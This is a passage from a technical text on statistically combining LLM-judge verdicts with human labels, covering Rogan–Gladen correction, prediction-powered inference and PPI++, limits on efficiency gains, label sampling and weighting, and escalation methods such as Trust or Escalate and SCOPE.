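Suppose raters have labelled 200 of a model's responses, and the judge has scored those 200 and another 5,000. The human labels give an unbiased but rough estimate of the model's score. The judge's verdicts give a precise estimate of how many responses the judge rates as good, which isn't the same as the model's score. Several statistical methods combine the two into one unbiased estimate, which may or may not be more precise than the human labels alone. These methods all treat the pooled human label as the truth, so they can't correct the raters' mistakes.

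### Bias in the raw judge score

Write $\theta$ for the human score, $q_1$ for the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ for its specificity. The judge passes a share $q_1$ of the good responses and a share $1-q_0$ of the bad ones, so its expected pass rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Subtracting $\theta$ gives the bias:

$$p - \theta = (1-q_0)(1-\theta) - (1-q_1)\theta$$

The first term is the share of all responses that the judge wrongly passes, and the second is the share it wrongly fails. In the earlier table of 200 responses, with $\theta$ = 0.60, $q_1$ = 0.90 and $q_0$ = 0.70, the bias is 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06, which is the gap between the judge's pass rate of 66% and the raters' 60%.

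Collecting more verdicts narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the estimate. With 5,000 verdicts, the usual margin of error is 1.3 points, so an evaluator would report a range of 64.7% to 67.3%. When Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates, such ranges almost never contained the true score.

The exceptions were close to the one score at which the two kinds of mistake cancel:

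$$\theta = \frac{1-q_0}{(1-q_0)+(1-q_1)} = \frac{0.30}{0.40} = 0.75$$

This judge overrates any model below 75% and underrates any model above it.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the first equation for $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, Youden's $J$, is a standard measure of test quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the raters'. Here $J$ is 0.60, and the corrected score is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 60%.

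Dividing by $J$ removes the bias but magnifies every error in the inputs. If the pass rate is off by 1 point, the corrected score is off by 1.7 points. The formula can also return impossible scores. If the judge passed only 25% of responses, the corrected score would be −8%, which Lee and colleagues' code replaces with zero.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate all three inputs. Let $n$ be the number of further judge verdicts, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the numbers of accepted and rejected responses in the calibration set. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

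$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

With 5,000 further verdicts, 120 accepted responses and 80 rejected ones, the calculation is:

- **Pass rate:** 0.66 × 0.34 / 5,000 = 0.000045
- **Specificity:** 0.40² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 80 = 0.000420
- **Sensitivity:** 0.60² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 120 = 0.000270

The sum is 0.000735. Dividing it by 0.60² gives 0.00204. The square root of that is 0.045, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±8.9 points. Lee and colleagues' code, which also adjusts for small samples, gives a range of 51% to 69%.

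That is worse than using the 200 human labels alone, which give a variance of 0.60 × 0.40 / 200 = 0.0012 and a margin of ±6.8 points. More verdicts from the judge would hardly help, because about 94% of the uncertainty comes from estimating its error rates. Even with unlimited verdicts, the margin would be ±8.6 points.

#### Allocating the calibration labels

Lee and colleagues reduce the variance by changing the mix of good and bad responses in the calibration set. For judges whose sensitivity and specificity are close to 1, they show that the best split is roughly

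$$m_0 = \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}\; m_1$$

The evaluator first estimates the error rates from a pilot, for example ten responses of each kind, and then uses the rule to divide the rest of the budget. The set needs more bad responses if the judge often passes bad responses, or if it often fails the responses of the model being evaluated.

In the worked case, the rule gives a split of 94 rejected and 106 accepted responses, which lowers the margin only from 8.9 to 8.7 points. The rule matters more for a weak model. If raters accepted 20% of the responses, an equal split would give a margin of 12.3 points, and the rule's split of 141 rejected and 59 accepted would give 10.7.

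The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows whether a response is good until someone has labelled it. In the worked case, raters would have to label about 235 of the model's responses to find 94 rejected ones. The rule is therefore most useful to an evaluator who already has labelled responses and can choose which to use.

### Control variates

A different approach starts from the human average and uses the judge's scores to adjust it. Suppose the judge passes 66% of the labelled responses but 68% of the 5,000 others. The labelled responses are probably slightly worse than the others by chance, so the evaluator should raise the human average a little. Statisticians call the judge's score, when used this way, a control variate.

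Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, brought the idea to language evaluation. They collected about 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers to questions, and used text-overlap metrics and a sentence-similarity score as control variates. They proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric could guarantee a lower variance, but their method reduced the number of human labels needed by only 7% to 13%.

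Their formula for the gain explains why. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the metric and average human opinion, and $\gamma$ is the variance from disagreement among raters divided by the variance from real differences between responses, then each human label does the work of

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

labels. The raters were noisy, with $\gamma$ close to 1 for most questions, and the metrics were weak. ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.31 with human judgements for one question-answering system. With $\gamma$ = 1 and a better correlation of 0.5, the gain is 2/1.75, or 1.14. Even a perfect metric would only double the value of the labels when $\gamma$ is 1.

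Asking raters better questions would therefore help, as would better metrics. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to edit a summary until it was good, and measured how much they edited, $\gamma$ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But each edited summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating, so it isn't clear that switching to edits would save money.

### Prediction-powered inference

Judges now correlate with people much better than ROUGE did, which has revived interest in the method. Its best-known modern form is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for machine predictions of any kind. The evaluator measures the judge's average error on the calibration set and subtracts it from the pass rate on the other responses:

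$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \text{pass rate on the } n \text{ others} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\text{judge}_j - \text{human}_j)$$

where $m$ is the number of responses in the calibration set, and each verdict is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one.

In the worked example, the judge overestimates the pass rate on the 200 labelled responses by 6 points. If it passes 66% of the other 5,000, the estimate is 66% − 6% = 60%. This calculation doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

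The estimate has two sources of error, which add up because the two sets of responses are separate:

1. The pass rate on the 5,000 others contributes 0.66 × 0.34 / 5,000 = 0.000045, as before.
2. The judge's error is +1, −1 or 0 for each labelled response. It is nonzero for 18% of them and averages 0.06, so its variance is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.1764. Dividing by 200 gives 0.000882.

The total is 0.000927, which gives a margin of ±6.0 points, slightly narrower than the ±6.8 from human labels alone.

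#### PPI++

Plain PPI relies on the judge to the same extent however good it is, so a bad enough judge makes the estimate worse than the human labels alone. The tuned version, PPI++, adds a factor $\lambda$ that controls how much the judge counts:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human average} + \lambda\,(\text{pass rate on the others} - \text{pass rate on the labelled})$$

With $\lambda$ = 0 this is the human average, and with $\lambda$ = 1 it is plain PPI. The value with the lowest variance is

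$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{human}, \text{judge})}{(1 + m/n)\,\text{Var}(\text{judge})}$$

The covariance is the share of responses that both sides accept minus the share expected by chance, or 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.144. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. So $\lambda^*$ is 0.144/(1.04 × 0.2244), or 0.617. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m} - \frac{\text{Cov}^2}{m\,(1+m/n)\,\text{Var}(\text{judge})} = 0.001200 - 0.000444 = 0.000756$$

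and the margin is ±5.4 points. Human labels alone would need 0.24/0.000756, or about 317 labels, to do as well, so the judge has saved the evaluator about 117 labels.

An evaluator would normally estimate $\lambda$ from the same 200 labels. This introduces a small bias, but Chaganty and colleagues show that, in their version, the bias shrinks faster than the margin of error as the number of labels grows.

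#### One formula for all four methods

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ reduces to the Rogan–Gladen correction when $\lambda = 1/J$. More generally, the PPI++ estimate is a weighted average of the Rogan–Gladen estimate, with weight $\lambda J$, and the human average, with weight $1-\lambda J$.

| Method | $\lambda$ | Weight on Rogan–Gladen | 95% margin | Worth in human labels |
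|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0% | ±6.8 | 200 |
| PPI++ | 0.617 | 37% | ±5.4 | 317.6 |
| PPI | 1 | 60% | ±6.0 | 258.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.667 | 100% | ±8.9 | 117.6 |

If the judge had passed 68% of the other 5,000 instead of 66%, the four estimates, in table order, would be 60.0%, 61.2%, 62.0% and 63.3%.

The last column also shows where PPI++ gets its advantage, since 317.6 is exactly 200 + 117.6. Rogan–Gladen uses the calibration set only to estimate the judge's error rates. It ignores that raters accepted 120 of the 200 responses, which is direct evidence about the model's score. PPI++ uses both kinds of evidence and weights each by its precision. The two main papers on the subject disagree about whether it is right to use that count of 120.

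### When the share of good responses changes

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, favour PPI++. They assume that the calibration set is a random sample of the responses under evaluation, and prove that plain PPI then has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also prove that, with large samples and pass-or-fail scores, no standard estimator can beat PPI++ with the best $\lambda$. In their simulations, the difference between Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ was largest for weak judges. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide.

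Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen, though they accept that its variance can be higher. They assume only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set as in the responses under evaluation; the share of good responses may differ. They consider this realistic because people often label a calibration set once, in advance, while new responses keep arriving and may get better or worse.

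Suppose the calibration labels come from an older model whose responses raters accepted 40% of the time, while the new model's true score is 60%. The judge's error rates are the same for both. It passes 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 54% of the older model's responses, so it overestimates that model's score by 14 points, compared with 6 for the new model. Plain PPI subtracts 14 points from the new model's 66% pass rate, giving 52%. PPI++ puts more weight on the old human average and gives 47%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 60%.

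The weighted average explains this pattern. Its Rogan–Gladen part estimates the new model's score, but its human part estimates the old one's, so the bias is

$$(1-\lambda J)\,(\theta_{\text{calibration}} - \theta)$$

Estimators that gain the most accuracy from the human average when the sample is random also lose the most when it isn't. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations with this judge. They held the true score at 50% and varied the calibration set's share of good responses from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. By the formula above, plain PPI would have been off by up to 10 points.

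Each result is correct under its own assumption, but an evaluator has much more control over Chen and colleagues' assumption. Drawing the responses for labelling at random from those under evaluation makes it true by design, and an evaluator who chooses them in some other way has to reweight them. Lee and colleagues' assumption is about how the judge behaves, which no sampling plan can guarantee. They acknowledge that it may fail if the length, style or type of responses affects the judge. That seems likely in many of the cases where the share of good responses has changed, since a new model or harder prompts would change other features of the responses too.

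PPI++ is therefore the better default when people can label a random sample of the responses. Rogan–Gladen is for evaluators who have only old labels but have good reason to think that the judge still makes mistakes at the same rate. Chen and colleagues leave changes in that rate to future work.

### Measuring error rates for each model

With Rogan–Gladen, an evaluator could save a lot of human labelling by measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new model, but only if the judge is equally good at assessing every model's responses.

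Suppose a new model makes more persuasive mistakes, and the judge's specificity on its responses is 0.50 instead of 0.70. If the model's true score is 60%, the judge passes 0.54 + 0.20 = 74% of its responses. Correcting this with the old specificity gives (0.74 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 73%. The pass rate is 8 points higher than it would be with the old error rates, and dividing by $J$ turns that into an error of 13 points, only slightly smaller than the raw judge score's error of 14 points.

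Fiedler found differences larger than this in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on their answers to multiple-choice biology questions. The answer key took the place of human raters. Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.53 on Qwen's and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Reusing one set of error rates for both models gave confident estimates that put the wrong model ahead. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the order right, although it overstated the difference.

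These questions have definite answers, so the effect may differ in size on open-ended requests. But there is no reason to expect judges to be more consistent on those, and the self-preference studies described earlier suggest that they aren't.

Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ for each model and reporting it with a confidence interval. If the intervals show that $J$ differs between models, the evaluator shouldn't share error rates across them. But sharing can be unsafe even when no difference is found. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still produced a clear winner between two models that were almost exactly tied.

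This removes much of Rogan–Gladen's practical appeal. Checking whether the old error rates still hold requires fresh labels for the new model, and with a random sample of fresh labels the evaluator can use PPI++. PPI++ also works better when the judge is bad. As $J$ approaches zero, the best $\lambda$ does too, and the PPI++ estimate approaches the average of the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unstable because it divides by $J$.

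### Tests on Arena votes

Both groups tested their methods on votes from Arena, hiding most of the votes and trying to recover the full result from the rest.

Chen and colleagues used comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes for each pair. They kept a random 10% of the votes as the calibration set, had GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 judge every comparison, and repeated the procedure for 1,000 random splits. The average widths of the 90% intervals were:

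| Method | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |
| PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

An interval 76 points wide is nearly useless. The uncorrected judge score had a worse problem, since its intervals never contained the true win rate for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

PPI++ clearly beat the other corrections, but it doesn't seem to have improved on the human votes alone. The 41 to 49 votes in the calibration set would by themselves give a 90% interval 24 to 26 points wide under the ordinary formula. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues calculated their intervals differently, but it is consistent with the quality of the judges, whose $J$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. In theory, that makes each human vote worth 2% to 28% more. With so few votes, the uncertainty in $\lambda$ could easily cancel a gain of that size.

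The judges' measured specificity also varied between model pairs. GPT-4o mini's was 0.74 for Claude against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for Claude against Qwen3 235B. Each figure is probably based on fewer than 30 votes, with a margin of error of nearly 20 points, so this is only weak evidence that the judges' error rates depend on the models being compared.

Lee and colleagues used older votes on six models from 2023. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and 10% of the votes for calibration, the Rogan–Gladen correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. To test whether the corrected estimate improves on using the same votes directly, they measured the sensitivity and specificity of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on comparisons involving Alpaca 13B. None was accurate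 enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than the votes alone.

When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 0.854 for Rogan–Gladen to be more accurate than human labels alone at even one true score, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. When both are 0.90, it is more accurate for true scores between 17% and 83%. With the judge in the worked case, whose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.70, it is never more accurate.

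Arena is also a hard test because single users' votes are noisy. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini did meet the requirement when estimating GPT-4's win rate. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest on Arena, so future judges may meet it there too.

This finding concerns Rogan–Gladen, and the same judges could still be useful with PPI++. With unlimited judge verdicts, Rogan–Gladen beats using the human labels alone exactly when PPI++ would more than double the effective number of human labels. A judge that falls short of that could still let PPI++ increase the effective number by half.

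### The limit of twice the data

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how much any such method can gain. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels across responses. They prove that no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, and that PPI++ reaches this limit as the number of judge verdicts grows. In the worked case $\rho^2$ is 0.385, so the limit is 1.63, and 200 labels can never be worth more than 325.

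Their second result gives the paper its subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". If the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives good responses, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and the gain is at most 2. This applies, for example, when the model gives good responses 90% of the time and the judge agrees with the human labels 88% of the time. In such cases the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad responses, so its verdicts provide little information about which responses are bad.

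The worked case doesn't meet this condition, because agreement is 82% and the model's score is only 60%. A factor of 2 is therefore possible in principle, but this judge isn't good enough to exceed 1.63. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.90, the limit would be 2.7. The same judge would help less with a stronger model. If the model's true score were 90%, the judge would agree with raters 88% of the time, and the limit would fall to 1.32.

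Agreement alone is a poor guide to the gain. Suppose a model scores 90% and a judge passes 90% of its responses at random. The judge agrees with the raters 82% of the time, as in the worked case, and its average error is zero. But its verdicts don't indicate which responses are good, so the gain is 1. An evaluator should calculate $\rho^2$ from the calibration set rather than rely on agreement.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the limit on real benchmarks. With GPT-4 judging MT-Bench comparisons, the limit was below 2 for all six models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, it exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer, instead of a plain right or wrong, helped somewhat, raising the gain slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B but not for models closer to the judge or better than it. These judges are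 now very old, but the proofs apply to any judge.

Dorner and colleagues point out ways around this limit. It applies when the evaluator labels a simple random sample, so more careful sampling might do somewhat better. The factor of 2 also applies only when judging is about as hard as doing the task, and for open-ended requests judging may well be easier. Noticing that a note is rude, for example, may be easier than writing a charming one. If the judge makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$. In the worked case, the judge errs on 18% of responses and the model on 40%, so the limit is about 4.4, far above the 1.63 achievable with this judge.

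### Getting more from the judge's verdicts

Extra automatic verdicts soon add little. In the worked case, 1,000 further verdicts make the 200 human labels worth 294, 5,000 make them worth 317, and an unlimited number would make them worth 325. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) found the same pattern on a product-search benchmark. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 queries with human labels reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 labelled queries would give alone. But 3,000 judged queries, or 100 for each labelled one, did almost as well. Judging the 60,000 cost $946, so judging 3,000 at the same price per query would have cost about $47.

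PPI++ can also waste information when a judge is good at some requests and bad at others. Suppose a judge recognises good explanations but tends to prefer jokes that people dislike. Across all the responses, the two tendencies partly cancel and the correlation with human labels is low, so PPI++ gives the judge almost no weight. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, propose using the judge only where it is informative, in this case for explanations. The estimate stays unbiased because the filter applies equally to the labelled and unlabelled responses. Finding where the judge is informative also takes labels, so with only 200 it is probably best to try one or two obvious divisions, such as type of request. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses a constrained maximum-likelihood method that builds in the judge's error rates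 and can let them vary between groups of responses.

When scores have more than two levels, a one-point increase in the judge's rating may not correspond to a one-point increase in the human rating, and PPI++ uses only a single factor to convert between the two scales. Chen and colleagues simulated judges with three possible ratings and found that PPI++ remained unbiased but lost precision when the steps were uneven. Estimating the average human score separately for each judge rating gave narrower intervals.

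Lee and colleagues extend Rogan–Gladen by replacing sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each possible rating to items with each true rating. In a simulation with 1,000 conference papers and six possible ratings, 250 papers deserved a "weak accept". The judge gave that rating to 312 on average, and the correction lowered the estimate to 265. But the standard error grew from 2.4 papers to 11.8, because the 200 calibration labels had to cover every rating. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare ratings before applying the correction.

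## Choosing which responses people should label

Most of the estimates in the last section assumed that people label a random sample of responses. If the judge scores 800 of 1,000 responses with high confidence, people could save effort by labelling only the other 200. Whether they should depends on what the labels are for.

An evaluator who wants to estimate a model's score needs human labels for a representative sample of responses, including easy ones. When the goal is to get each verdict right, as in filtering training data, people should instead label the responses the judge is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the judge is confident about 800 of 1,000 responses and unsure about the other 200. If it is wrong about 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, it makes 160 mistakes in total. Labelling 140 responses at random would correct about 22 mistakes, while labelling 140 of the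 unsure ones would correct about 56.

### Random, stratified and uncertainty-based samples

In a random sample, every response has the same chance of selection, so the plain average of the labels is an unbiased estimate of the score. The sample also gives a fair picture of the judge's mistakes. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), on an AI system for analysing brain scans, reports such a check. The researchers drew a random 20% of their automatic verdicts, 272 in total, checked them by hand and confirmed 261. The other 11 were each off by one step on the scale. They compared each item with the recorded verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

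In a stratified sample, the evaluator divides the responses into groups, called strata, and samples from each so that small groups get some labels too. For *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two raters labelled twelve cases from each of five strata. The judge agreed with them on 83% of the 60 cases. In the other ten, it rejected correct answers because they used a paraphrase, another name or different units. Like the figure from ANCHOR's balanced sample, this agreement rate describes only the labelled cases.

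Uncertainty-based selection favours the responses for which the judge's scores are least certain. It usually finds more mistakes per label, but the labelled responses are harder than the rest, so their unweighted average is biased. Any sample that targets suspicious cases has the same problem. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) used targeted human review to find out why judges seemed to raise false alarms about answers based on source documents. Some apparent false alarms can be correct, because the answer contains a different error from the one the researchers tried to induce. According to the study, this review explains the false alarms but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

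### Weighting labels by the chance of selection

In the earlier example of 800 confident and 200 unsure responses, people label 40 of the confident group and accept 36, then label 100 of the unsure group and accept 50. The acceptance rate among labelled responses is 86/140, or 61%. This underestimates the rate for all 1,000 responses, because unsure responses make up 71% of the labels but only 20% of the responses.

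The remedy is to divide each label by its chance of selection. A confident response had a 40/800 chance, so each label in that group stands for 20 responses. An unsure response had a 100/200 chance, so each label stands for two. The weighted score is

$$\frac{36 \times 20 + 50 \times 2}{1{,}000} = 82\%$$

Weighting removes the bias, but the sample is still an inefficient way to estimate the score. The evaluator could have spent the same 140 labels differently:

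| Sample | Confident | Unsure | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hard cases, weighted | 40 | 100 | ±7.7 points |
| Simple random | about 112 | about 28 | ±6.4 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 112 | 28 | ±5.8 points |
| Stratified, best split | 99 | 41 | ±5.6 points |

The best split gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its human labels, here 800 × 0.3 and 200 × 0.5. The responses the scorer is unsure about get more than their share, but far fewer than 100 labels. An evaluator who wants only the score would do better with a simple random sample than by giving 100 labels to these hard cases.

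Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, apply the same principle to one response at a time. As each response arrives, their method uses the judges' scores and the labels collected so far to set the probability that a person will label it, then selects it at random with that probability. The probability is higher when the human label is harder to predict. Because the method records each probability, it can weight the labels correctly however biased the judges are. It also uses the judges' scores to reduce the variance, much as PPI does.

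Every response has at least a fixed minimum chance of being chosen for labelling. If the chance were zero for some kind of response, no weight could make up for the missing labels. A very low minimum is also risky. At a 1% chance, each label counts as 100 responses, so changing one label from accept to reject would lower the overall score for a set of 1,000 responses by 10 percentage points.

On votes from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. These intervals stay valid even if the evaluator checks the result after every label and stops once it is precise enough. This flexibility requires more labels, since the fixed sample of 384 calculated earlier gives an interval of the same width.

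### Escalation

When the aim is to get each verdict right, one option is escalation, which means keeping the judge's verdicts on the responses where it is confident and passing the rest to people. If people labelled all 200 unsure responses correctly, the 80 mistakes in the confident group would remain, and the overall error rate would fall from 16% to 8%.

The evaluator has to choose a measure of confidence and a minimum threshold. Two methods for pairwise comparisons use a calibration set to choose the threshold, and offer a guarantee about the judge's verdicts that are kept.

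#### Trust or Escalate

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that judges were overconfident, whether confidence was measured by a score the judge stated or by the probability it gave its verdict. So they prompt the judge several times, typically five, each time with examples of one person's past choices. They average the probability of each verdict across these "simulated annotators" and use the higher average as the confidence. Confidence is low when imitating different people leads the judge to different verdicts.

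With GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval data, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095. Most of the improvement probably came from averaging over several prompts, since examples with random labels already reduced the gap to 0.113.

To set the threshold, the evaluator starts with a very strict one and relaxes it step by step. At each step, the evaluator counts the judge's mistakes among the calibration verdicts the threshold keeps and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. The evaluator uses the last threshold before that limit exceeds the chosen maximum. For example, if the maximum is 10%, the confidence level is 90% and a threshold keeps 300 calibration verdicts, at most 22 of them can be wrong. That is an observed error rate of 7.3%, which is below 10% to allow for the chance that the calibration set contains unusually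 few mistakes.

The guarantee is that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, the error rate among the verdicts the judge keeps will not exceed the maximum. It applies to those verdicts as a group, so the judge could still have a much higher error rate on one kind of request. It also assumes that the calibration set is a random sample of the same kind of comparisons the judge will be used on.

In Jung and colleagues' full method, a comparison goes to a stronger judge model when the current judge's confidence is low, and the last judge abstains if its confidence is also low. An evaluator can send those abstentions to people. With Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in sequence, and a target of 85% agreement with people on Arena comparisons, the judges decided 63.2% of the comparisons. They met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-4 Turbo decided every comparison,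 it agreed with people only about 78% of the time.

Stricter agreement targets leave people many more comparisons to label. In a test where the calibration and test comparisons involved different models, the judges decided 72.1% of the comparisons at a target of 80% agreement but only 31.8% at 90%. The guarantee still held in more than 90% of splits.

The simulated annotators also don't seem worth their cost. Using five instead of one raised the share of comparisons kept only from 60.9% to 63.2%, while more than quadrupling the cost of the method.

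The comparisons that the automatic judges escalated to human raters were harder for the raters too. On average, 81.5% of raters chose the majority answer on these comparisons, compared with 90.2% on those the judges did not escalate. Each escalated comparison therefore needs several raters.

#### SCOPE

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, measure uncertainty by having the judge compare each pair in both orders. They average its two probabilities that response A is better, call the result $\bar p$, and calculate the entropy:

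$$s = -\left[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\right]$$

The highest possible value of $s$ is 0.69, when $\bar p$ is 0.5. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.8 in the other, $\bar p$ is 0.85 and $s$ is 0.42. If it gives 0.95 and 0.15, $\bar p$ is 0.55 and $s$ is 0.69, so the judge abstains even though it strongly favoured one response in each order. The method needs the judge's internal probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

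The threshold is the loosest one for which

$$\text{mistakes} \le \alpha \times \text{verdicts kept} - 1$$

on the calibration set, where $\alpha$ is the maximum error rate. With a maximum of 10% and 300 verdicts kept, SCOPE allows 29 mistakes, while Trust or Escalate allows 22. SCOPE can be looser because it promises less: its limit applies to the average over many calibration sets, not to 90% of them. In one test, the average error rate was 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so many individual runs must have exceeded 10%.

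Even the guarantee about the average can fail, because the proof treats the calibration responses and a new response as interchangeable, although only the calibration responses helped to set the threshold. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes. In about 11% of calibration sets, its ten least uncertain verdicts will all be right. SCOPE will then start keeping the judge's verdicts on new responses, and 20% of those will be wrong. The problem is probably small when uncertainty predicts mistakes and the calibration set is large, since the average error in Badshah and colleagues' main tests stayed between 9.7% and 9.9%.

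The share of verdicts a judge keeps depends on the judge and the task. At a 10% limit, the share on MT-Bench ranged from 24.6% for Qwen2.5 7B to 54.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. On RewardBench, it ranged from 59.4% to 98.3%. On the harder JudgeBench, the two smaller judges kept only 2.3% and 11.4%. These judges are old open models, and the tests excluded ties.

Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE kept 1.1 to 3.2 times as many verdicts as Trust or Escalate on MT-Bench. However, their version of Trust or Escalate counted the simulated annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities, so its confidence could take only three values. The original method would probably have kept more verdicts than their version did.

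Judges kept nearly as many verdicts with about 200 calibration labels as with 1,000, but the labels had to be accurate. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, the share of verdicts that Llama kept on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 2.2%. Even a perfect judge would seem wrong 10% of the time against such labels, so a 10% error limit is realistic only with carefully pooled labels.

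### Where another label would help

An automatic judge's score can be uncertain because people disagree about the response or because the judge can't predict how people would rate it. Collecting more labels helps only with the second problem. In September 2026, Lail proposed a way to separate the two.

The method treats the judge's prediction of how people will vote as if it were worth $\lambda$ human labels, then adds the $n$ labels already collected. If $m_j$ is the resulting estimate of the share of people who would give verdict $j$, the expected benefit of one more label is

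$$\Delta = \frac{1 - \sum_j m_j^2}{(\lambda + n + 1)^2}$$

Suppose the judge predicts that people will be evenly split on each of two notes to the neighbour, and each prediction counts as much as five human labels. One note has no human labels, and the other has ten, five for and five against. Total uncertainty is the same for both, but $\Delta$ is 0.5/36 for the first and 0.5/256 for the second, so another label is about seven times as useful on the unlabelled note.

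Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with known odds, using rolls in place of human labels. GPT-5.6 Terra acted as the judge, predicting the results from descriptions that ranged from uninformative to detailed. The estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the judge's actual error, but at only 0.08 with how evenly the die's odds were spread, which stood in for disagreement. The judge's own stated confidence was useless, averaging 91 out of 100 for dice with uninformative descriptions and 15 for dice whose odds it predicted almost perfectly.

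The second test used the 3,113 sentence pairs described earlier. The method had access to between 0 and 10 labels per pair, and each selection rule chose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Greatest ignorance (information gained from a label) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Greatest ignorance ($\Delta$) | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
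| Greatest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Total uncertainty, the most obvious rule, did no better than choosing at random. But the more complicated rules didn't clearly beat choosing the pairs with the fewest labels. Lail had planned $\Delta$ against total uncertainty as the main comparison, and the advantage of $\Delta$ could also be due to chance. For now, an evaluator whose responses have uneven numbers of labels can start with those that have the fewest. If none has a label yet and the judge is about equally reliable on all of them, Lail's method ranks them almost the same way as total uncertainty.

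Researchers also divide labelling between people and models when they prepare training data. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model first labels all the data. A reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, then helps identify labels that are probably wrong. People correct those, and the process repeats. This suits training, which needs correct labels. To estimate a score from the corrections, an evaluator would also need people to label some randomly chosen responses, because responses with no chance of going to a person have no usable weight.

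### Confident mistakes

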